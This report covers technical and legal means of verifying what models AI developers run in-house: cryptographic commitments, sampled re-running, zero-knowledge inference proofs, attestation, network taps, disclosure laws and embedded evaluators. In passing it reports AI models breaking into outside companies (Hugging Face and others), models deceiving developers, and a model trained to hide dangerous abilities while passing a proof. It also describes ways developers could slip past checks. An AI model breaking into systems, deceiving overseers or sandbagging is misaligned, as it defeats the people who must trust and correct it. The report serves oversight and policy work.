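- The model that staff use for AI research is a specific one that passed agreed tests.
- A training run followed agreed code and data.

A rival would also want proof that the developer has no undeclared chips. Otherwise all three claims could be true of one data centre while the developer broke the agreement in another.

### Committing to a model in advance

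Most of the methods start with a cryptographic commitment. The developer puts the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the checker. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. This stops the developer from later passing off another model as the one it committed to.

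Developers can commit to their logs in the same way. They hash every entry, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one string is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million entries. A developer can later reveal any one entry and prove that it was in the log by supplying about 20 hashes, without showing the other entries.

Hashing takes little computation even for the largest models, and the checker has to trust only the hash function. But a hash commitment doesn't show that the developer ran the model. It is also a poor way to ban a model, because slightly rounding the weights would change the hash and leave the model's abilities almost intact. An agreement would instead need a list of permitted models and a rule against running anything else. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working draft by Cankaya,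 includes a rule like this among its examples and applies it to models that a company uses only in-house.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A checker can test a developer's records by repeating some of the computation. Shavit proposed this for training in 2023, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the idea further that year. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the method, the developer regularly saves the weights during training and records which data it used between saves. The checker picks some of these intervals at random, loads the weights saved at the start of each, and repeats the training to see whether it produces the weights saved at the end.

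Repeating 1% of the intervals takes about 1% of the original computing. The developer also has to store the saved weights. At two bytes per weight, each save of a model with 1 trillion weights would take about 2 terabytes. Reinforcement learning would make the records larger, because the checker would also need the model's attempts at its tasks and whatever its tools returned.

Whoever repeats the training needs the weights and the data, so the developer has to trust the place where this happens. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning and inference in which the checker repeats the work inside secure hardware that keeps the data hidden, and accepts small numerical differences. A developer could also write a false record designed to pass the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and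 data designed to fool partial re-running as an open research problem.

Inference is hard to repeat exactly. Computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010. A busy server processes many requests together, and *Vosti* (2026) explains that the grouping can affect the order of these additions. Occasionally the tiny difference leads the model to pick another word, which may change the rest of its answer.

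One solution is to make the software give the same output every time. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, checks it in a fixed order and redoes any part that doesn't match. It also reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, have recently adopted a method for making output repeatable.

Alternatively, the checker can allow for the noise. A model usually picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the checker re-runs the model with the same seed, so an honest answer should match almost everywhere. The paper tested whether this could detect a provider that had compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to save money. With 300 tokens of output, the method's score ranked a compressed model as more suspicious than an honest one more than 99.9%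 of the time. The developer does almost no extra work, but the checker needs the weights, the prompt and the seed.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also tries to reduce the checker's work. Its method uses statistical differences between the calculations of different models and takes milliseconds, whereas earlier cryptographic proofs took minutes. But the guarantee depends partly on those differences holding.

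Checkers can learn a lot from a small sample. If 1% of the records are false and they check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The chance of finding a false record is about the same whether the company has 100,000 records or 100 million. The share of records that are false matters much more. If only 0.1% were false, 300 checks would find a false record just 26% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 checks.

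The 30,000 research agents in the earlier example used 1.5% of a company's chips to produce their output. If the company had recorded their work as customer requests to a permitted model, 300 checks, weighted by chip time, would catch the false records 99% of the time. Eight checks per period would reach the 11% detection rate that deterred cheating in the simplest version of the repeated game. When the cheater kept a lasting lead, deterrence required a 44% detection rate, which would take 39 checks.

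But a larger sample can also produce more false alarms, because numerical noise can make an honest record fail the test. If this happens once in 1,000 checks, running 300 checks per period will produce at least one false alarm in about a quarter of periods. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, since the cause could be a software fault or a memory error.

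### Proving a calculation without revealing the weights

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show what its computers ran without giving the checker the model's weights. The developer expresses the model's calculation as equations between polynomials, and the checker tests them at a point picked at random from $N$ possible points. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false equation passes with probability at most $d/N$, which is negligible when $N$ is large enough. In the system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), $N$ is about $2\times10^{37}$. The proof also masks the numbers it contains, so the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the equations hold.

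These proofs used to be practical only for small models. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released a prototype called FlashProve. They had tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes roughly 72 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

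Proving everything would take far too much computation, but a rival needs proof of only a sample. At 110 tokens per second, one chip could prove 300 requests of that size in about 47 minutes. A model with 100 billion active weights might take six times as long, still very little computing time for a company with thousands of chips. The company would have to commit to all its records before the sample was chosen, so that it could not tailor them to the sample.

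A more serious problem is that the model in the proof differs slightly from the one that companies normally run. Proofs work with whole numbers, so the researchers had to replace the model's usual arithmetic. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test in which none of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A checker who insisted on exact matches would have rejected every reply, although nobody had cheated. FlashProve can instead apply a looser rule, but this gives less assurance that the right model wrote the reply.

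Solberg avoids the mismatch by having the developer use the whole-number model for its actual work. Sable proves entire replies, including the random choices, from models with about 32 billion weights. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Sable can handle 16,384 tokens at once. But its version of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, matches the original's first choice of token only 86% of the time. The proofs also leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model, so the current system suits only models whose weights are already public.

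*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove that ordinary inference was done correctly, without changing the arithmetic. The system checks a random sample of the steps and allows for rounding errors. At its default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song, an independent researcher, reports that a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time, so the method is far from working at the scale of frontier models.

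Proofs could also show that a model passed an agreed test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses the questions, and the developer then proves the model's score. Because the weights are committed first, the developer cannot retrain the model to suit the auditor's choice. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove at a length of 512 tokens. But the proof would be just as valid if the developer had trained the model to hide its dangerous abilities.

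Proving an entire training run is far harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. Even if a frontier model took no longer per step, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says training is hard to prove because it lasts a long time, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex than inference. Some researchers are more optimistic, including Peigné, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). For now, rerunning parts of the recorded training looks much more practical.

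### Signed records from the chip

Some AI chips can produce a signed record of what they are running, a process called attestation. The chip hashes the software and model it loads, then signs the result with a secret key. A checker compares the signed hash with the one the developer committed to. If they match, the checker knows that the chip loaded the approved model, even though the checker never saw the model.

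The checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it protects the keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current systems offer only limited protection against physical tampering. They are also usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

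Two American companies that use Nvidia chips might accept Nvidia's signature more readily than the American and Chinese governments would. But Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so a rival relying on TPU attestation would have to trust a competitor's hardware. Song also points out that attestation designed for confidential-computing chips does not extend to TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

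Companies have their own reasons to improve this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. A company that installs secure hardware to prevent theft would already have some of what it needs to prove to rivals what its computers ran.

### Recorders outside the chip

A checker who doesn't trust the chips can record the data that passes between them. Cankaya's draft uses network taps, simple devices attached to the cables in a data centre. The taps hash the traffic and give the checker only the signed hashes, while the company keeps the data. Later the checker picks some hashes at random, and the company has to put the matching data into a sealed computer system, which repeats the computation and releases only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the company used a permitted model.

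Neither side needs to trust the other's processors, because several simple devices from different suppliers make the same calculation and the parties compare the results. They do have to trust the wiring and the guards who protect it from tampering. Cankaya aims for equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, also offers a schematic design for a recording device at the edge of a cluster.

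This approach could help catch companies that use a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, and the other methods mostly ignore it. A proof that the right model wrote some code does not show whether the code was for AI research or a safety test. The sealed system could examine the prompts and answers, although the parties would still have to agree on what counts as research.

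Other designs put a guard processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such system, FlexHEG, in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the work the company declared. It could also control which other chips the chip communicates with. Some proposals would also prevent a large training run from starting until every party to the agreement had signed its approval. Rivals would then have less need to detect forbidden training, but each company would have a veto over the others' large training runs.

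Power meters reveal less about a company's secrets than network taps do, but also less about what the chips are doing.

### Work that never entered the records

Random checks can find false records but cannot detect work that nobody recorded. If a company keeps a million honest records of one cluster and none of another, all 300 checks will pass, and checking all million records would not reveal the omission.

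Proofs of individual answers have the same weakness. Song notes that such a proof shows the company holds a valid record of the computation, but doesn't show which chips performed it. A company's staff could use the withheld model on other chips, and the company could still prove that it answered every customer with a permitted model.

The chip-hour accounting described earlier could expose unrecorded work on known chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, FlexHEG could use the same accounting to show that certain operations did not take place. But the checker would need to know how efficiently the company can use its chips. If a company declares a training run on 200,000 chips at 40% of their maximum speed, but its engineers have secretly reached 41%, the company frees up the equivalent of about 4,900 chips. That is more than the 3,000 chips the research agents needed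 to produce their output. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of achievable efficiency among the unsolved research problems.

The checker could also test the chips' memory, since a model has to be in memory to run. If the company has to fill each chip's spare memory with random data and quickly answer questions about that data, little room is left for a hidden model. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report mentions a similar proposal from Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research institute, as a way to avoid replacing or modifying data-centre hardware. The checker would have to repeat the test without warning, because the company could otherwise load the hidden model as soon as the test ended.

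These methods work only on chips the checker knows about. A reliable inventory would help show that there are no others, and employees might reveal an undeclared data centre.

### How much of this works today

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six "layers". Three are technical: security features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. After reviewing the research and interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that each layer could eventually provide substantial evidence on its own, and that combining them would protect against the failure of any one.

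The layers that rely on people are closest to being ready, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They also focus on activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The research agents in the example are near the lower end of that range, and a smaller group could fall below it.

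In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Oxford, estimate how much governments could verify now and after five years of serious effort. They think governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could by then. Governments might also be able to verify an agreement on detecting and responding to emergencies involving computing. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify.

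One of their plans for data centres requires special verification hardware at each site and a separate computing centre that both sides trust. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and companies that can easily spread training across several sites. This makes their optimism more persuasive, but the five-year estimate also depends on governments paying for the work and allowing the equipment to be installed.

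The individual methods are at very different stages:

| Method | State in late 2026 | Scale reached | What a rival must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Exists | Any model | The hash function |
| Repeating parts of training | Prototypes | Fine-tuning | The training records and the place where the checker repeats the work |
| Repeating inference | Prototypes, with a pilot under way | A rack of Nvidia H200 chips in the pilot | The reference software and the place where it runs |
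| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Prototypes | 400 billion weights, in whole-number form | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Attestation | Exists in some commercial chips | Usually impractical for the largest models | The chip maker, its keys and protection against tampering |
| Network taps | Designs, with a pilot under way | The same rack of H200 chips | The installation and the guards |
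| Proof that no other work took place | Proposed | None at a frontier developer | A complete account of the chips |

Amodo is building the pilot, which combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method for repeating inference. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make the results more useful than a company's own demonstration.

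The easiest claim to prove to a rival is probably that a particular set of chips is serving an approved model, but even this is not yet routine. Anthropic released FlashProve as research software, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use it. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a company could let an independent inspector watch engineers load an approved model, and then seal the room.

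## What must developers disclose about models they keep in-house?

Cryptographic proofs and network taps are still mostly prototypes, but governments can already require written reports, and several do. Most of their rules take effect when a company releases a model. The few that cover models used only by a company's own staff require the company to report to officials, who keep the information confidential.

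### California's confidential summaries

The main American law on the subject is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a system card with the same information is enough.

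SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish anything about a model that it gives only to its own staff. The same is true of a model that it lends to an outsider mainly for testing.

The law does cover internal use in other ways. The developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the company reviews its precautions before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

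Rival developers can't read those summaries. Only officials with a specific need to know may see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised figures on safety incidents, but that report doesn't include information from the internal-use summaries.

Even the officials may not learn much from the summaries. SB 53 doesn't prescribe what a summary must contain, so a company could perhaps leave out the model's name, how many staff use it and what they use it for. The developer can also choose a different "reasonable" schedule for sending them. The law requires the office to review reports of safety incidents but not the summaries, so a developer could send accurate ones for years without anyone checking them.

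Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

A different provision might help rivals more. It lets the attorney general seek the same penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If two companies each wrote the same limit on internal use into their frameworks, the state could enforce both promises. The law also bans materially false statements about compliance with a framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But a developer can change its framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later, so a rival might rely for a month on a promise that no longer existed. The attorney general would also have to find out about a breach. An earlier version of the bill would have helped by requiring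 annual independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the enacted law does not require them.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger. The Institute for Progress concluded that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose its break-in at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

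The deadlines also run from the day the developer discovers the incident. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic discovered it. A deadline of 15 days, or even one day, would not have started until Anthropic knew.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of these incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. That fairly describes Anthropic's case, but it is less true of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the independent checks the two recommend.

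### New York, Illinois and Europe

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a framework that covers models in internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

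Illinois's legislature passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, in 2026. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it differs from the other two mainly by requiring independent audits. An auditor can find out whether a company's account is true, while a regulator that only receives reports may never learn this.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' precautions, and its AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. The bills might have helped a rival decide which auditors to trust, but neither would have required a company to reveal what it runs in-house.

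Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the European Union's AI Act relies more on disclosure to regulators. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The notice can come before training ends, and the Commission is supposed to keep a public list of such models, so a rival might learn of one early.

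However, the European duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market. The act excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market, and its preamble leaves out models that a company uses purely for internal processes, with some exceptions. A developer that plans to keep a model for its own engineers can therefore argue that it need not notify the Commission, although it would have to do so early if it planned to sell the model in Europe.

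Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to reduce risk. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Fines under the act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for a false report, much more than in California.

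### The FRONTIER Act

As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the states were still acting without one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill that would give rivals the most information is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July.

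That bill would require a developer that lost control of a model to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. This rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of risk from internal use, much as they do in California, but a federal official would have to review each one.

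Under the bill, a large developer would also hire an independent auditor each year to determine whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, both of which rivals could read.

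The largest companies would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions were good enough, including for models they use internally. This would apply to developers that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The assessor would report at least every six months, and the company would again publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the Commerce Department thought the redactions were excessive, it could examine the full text.

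| Rule | Trigger | What the developer provides | Deadline | Recipient | What a rival sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, release | A new model becomes available to outsiders | Summaries of risk assessments | By the release | The public | Everything except redactions |
| SB 53, internal use | The company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
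| SB 53, incidents | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | A description | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Anonymised yearly figures |
| RAISE Act, incidents | The developer determines that an incident occurred | A report | 72 hours | New York State | It has no right to the report |
| EU AI Act | Training of a model for the EU market reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP | A notification | Two weeks | European Commission | Perhaps an entry on a public list |
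| FRONTIER Act, internal use (proposed) | A large developer uses frontier models in-house | A summary of risks | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Commerce Department | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, assessor (proposed) | The developer passes the size thresholds | An outside assessment | At least every six months, with publication 30 days later | Commerce Department and the public | A summary and a redacted report |

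These reports would still arrive slowly. If a company began cheating just after one assessment, up to seven months could pass before the next one became public. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, the company's models could by then handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. With only the yearly audit, the gap could be 13 months, and the tasks could be about 9.5 times as long.

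The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, so as training becomes more efficient, a model powerful enough to worry a rival could fall below the threshold.

The Secretary of Commerce would also gain the power to suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless it specified otherwise, a suspension order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model, so a company could not evade it by slightly altering the model and renaming it.

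None of this is law, and the text is changing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has been rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Those duties could bear directly on what rivals fear most about internal use, but at the end of November she had released only an outline. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the outline would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties in the same areas.

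The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican is president. The state laws remain in force. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override them have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

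Another pending bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has a reporting trigger closer to rivals' concerns. Introduced in June 2026, it would require companies to report on models they keep in-house, including any that had shown, unprompted, an ability to materially speed up or automate AI research. The Institute for Progress describes these as reports to the government, so a competitor would again have to rely on officials.

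Some developers want more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for outside testers to examine every model above a compute threshold, and for the government to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous ones. He compares this with the regulation of aircraft and drugs. The tests could cover models that are never sold, but the power to block deployment would do little about internal use unless the law defined "deployment" to include it.

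### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish

Most of what rivals know about each other's internal models comes from what developers choose to publish. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed more about how its staff used its models, and OpenAI disclosed more about what its models had produced and where they had gone wrong.

Anthropic has published the date when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and their estimates of how much it helped them. It also publishes risk reports, which cover models in internal use. When it introduced these in February, it said it would issue one every three to six months and sometimes give outside reviewers an unredacted or lightly redacted copy. METR, for instance, used extensive non-public data to review the section on automated research. A competitor can read METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence for them.

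OpenAI published proofs from its unreleased mathematics model but left out the model's name and the prompts. It described the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack had exposed it.

Someone who read all of this would still not know which models either company's staff are using today. Omissions are also harder to notice in a blog post than in a legal filing. When a company redacts a document that SB 53 requires, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. No such rule applies when a company leaves a model out of a voluntary announcement.

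The Institute for Progress lists facts that would be more useful, including how far internal models outperform public ones, how a company divides its computing between training, research and customers, and how often people review the work it delegates to AI. Few laws require companies to disclose any of this, and the institute would prefer that they publish it voluntarily. It thinks the commercial risks are manageable, partly because leading developers already know most of the industry's technical trends. That argument is less convincing for figures about a single company. A rival that learned exactly how far behind it was might race harder, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

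Developers can also share information with each other privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is one of the few arrangements in which competitors are the intended recipients. But members mostly decide for themselves what to share, and the agreement is meant to help them manage common dangers. A warning that models can now find a certain kind of software flaw is useful for defence and may hint at what the sender has in-house, but it is not a statement that the sender has stopped using a model.

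### Employees who know that a report is false

If a company lies to a regulator, its own employees may report it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

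Suppose 20 people know a quarterly summary is false, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it that quarter. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. That would exceed the 11% detection rate needed in the simplest version of the repeated game, but not the 44% needed when a cheater keeps a valuable lead. If only three people know, the chance is about 3%. Companies that restrict a secret model to a small team for security reasons also reduce the number of people who could report a false summary.

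This whistleblower protection has gaps that matter for an agreement between rivals. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who only uses the forbidden model. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation to the authorities, but contractors may have less protection. The California Legislature listed the attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company as recipients of protected reports, but not competitors or journalists.

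Breaking a private promise to a rival does not in itself violate SB 53 or create a catastrophic danger, so there may be nothing illegal to report. The breach would become reportable if the company had written the promise into its published framework or made a materially false statement about following it.

Even a successful report might never reach the rival. The attorney general can share it with other parts of government, and from 2027 must publish yearly information about such reports. Because that information is anonymised, a competitor could learn only that someone at an unnamed company had made a report.

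### Would a public finding be enough?

A developer can therefore report completely and honestly to a regulator without giving a rival any more assurance. If the rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer is cheating, and the regulator stays silent whatever it learns, the rival's estimate stays at 20%.

The obvious reply is that the regulator need not publish the report. It could keep the secrets and announce only whether the company had complied, which is the arrangement Coe and Vaynman suggest for arms control. Suppose that officials would clear 95% of honest companies and 30% of cheats. After a favourable finding, the rival's estimate would fall to

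$$\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.95}\approx7\%.$$

That is much lower than the 16% chance of cheating estimated after a quarter without leaks or other outside signs. But how much a favourable finding helps depends on how thorough the investigation is. If the officials only read what the company sends them, they might clear 80% of companies that cheat, and a favourable finding would lower the estimate only to about 17%.

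Investigations need experts. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. It has also recommended a staff of 184, which it considers a minimum. California, however, assigned the job of receiving internal-use summaries to an office that mainly handles disasters.

The framework must also say which uses are off limits. Otherwise, an official's finding that a company followed it doesn't show whether the company is withholding a risky system. Two companies could adopt the same wording, as far as competition law allows, and each would then learn from the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits whether the other had complied. Under SB 53, the closest thing to a public finding is a lawsuit by the attorney general, and the absence of one could mean either that the company complied or that nobody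 checked.

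## What do evaluators working inside the companies see and report?

Officials who only read what a company sends them may never learn that a report is false. An embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's, has a better chance of finding out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called such evaluators "the key step" for verifying any commitment to slow AI development.

The essay, which appeared in September, proposes that every frontier developer give evaluators ongoing access. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei thinks this would need government support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A company can admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately.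 The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this argument. But the details of the break-in support the argument, since OpenAI never meant to release the prototype involved.

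### Promises of access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets evaluation standards, published an open letter that also cites calls for embedded evaluation from the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is an attempt to define what the companies had promised. Under its conditions, evaluators would have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and would have no other significant commercial business with the company. Companies could redact a report only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, such as trade secrets and security. Evaluators would also have protection against retaliation, including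 funding that continues when their findings are unflattering. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September, is much vaguer. Its single page lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but, according to Reuters, does not say how the reviews should work. A company could plausibly satisfy it by inviting an auditor to read a few documents. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

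The companies and evaluators negotiated the details privately, and trade secrets soon became a problem. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

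The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But staff may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and evaluators who see only one company cannot compare it with its competitors.

### METR's team at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced the most extensive arrangement so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers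 employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the withheld information. The day before this arrangement was announced, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

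METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR has similar publication rights but much wider access.

Anthropic compares having evaluators work inside AI companies to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily.

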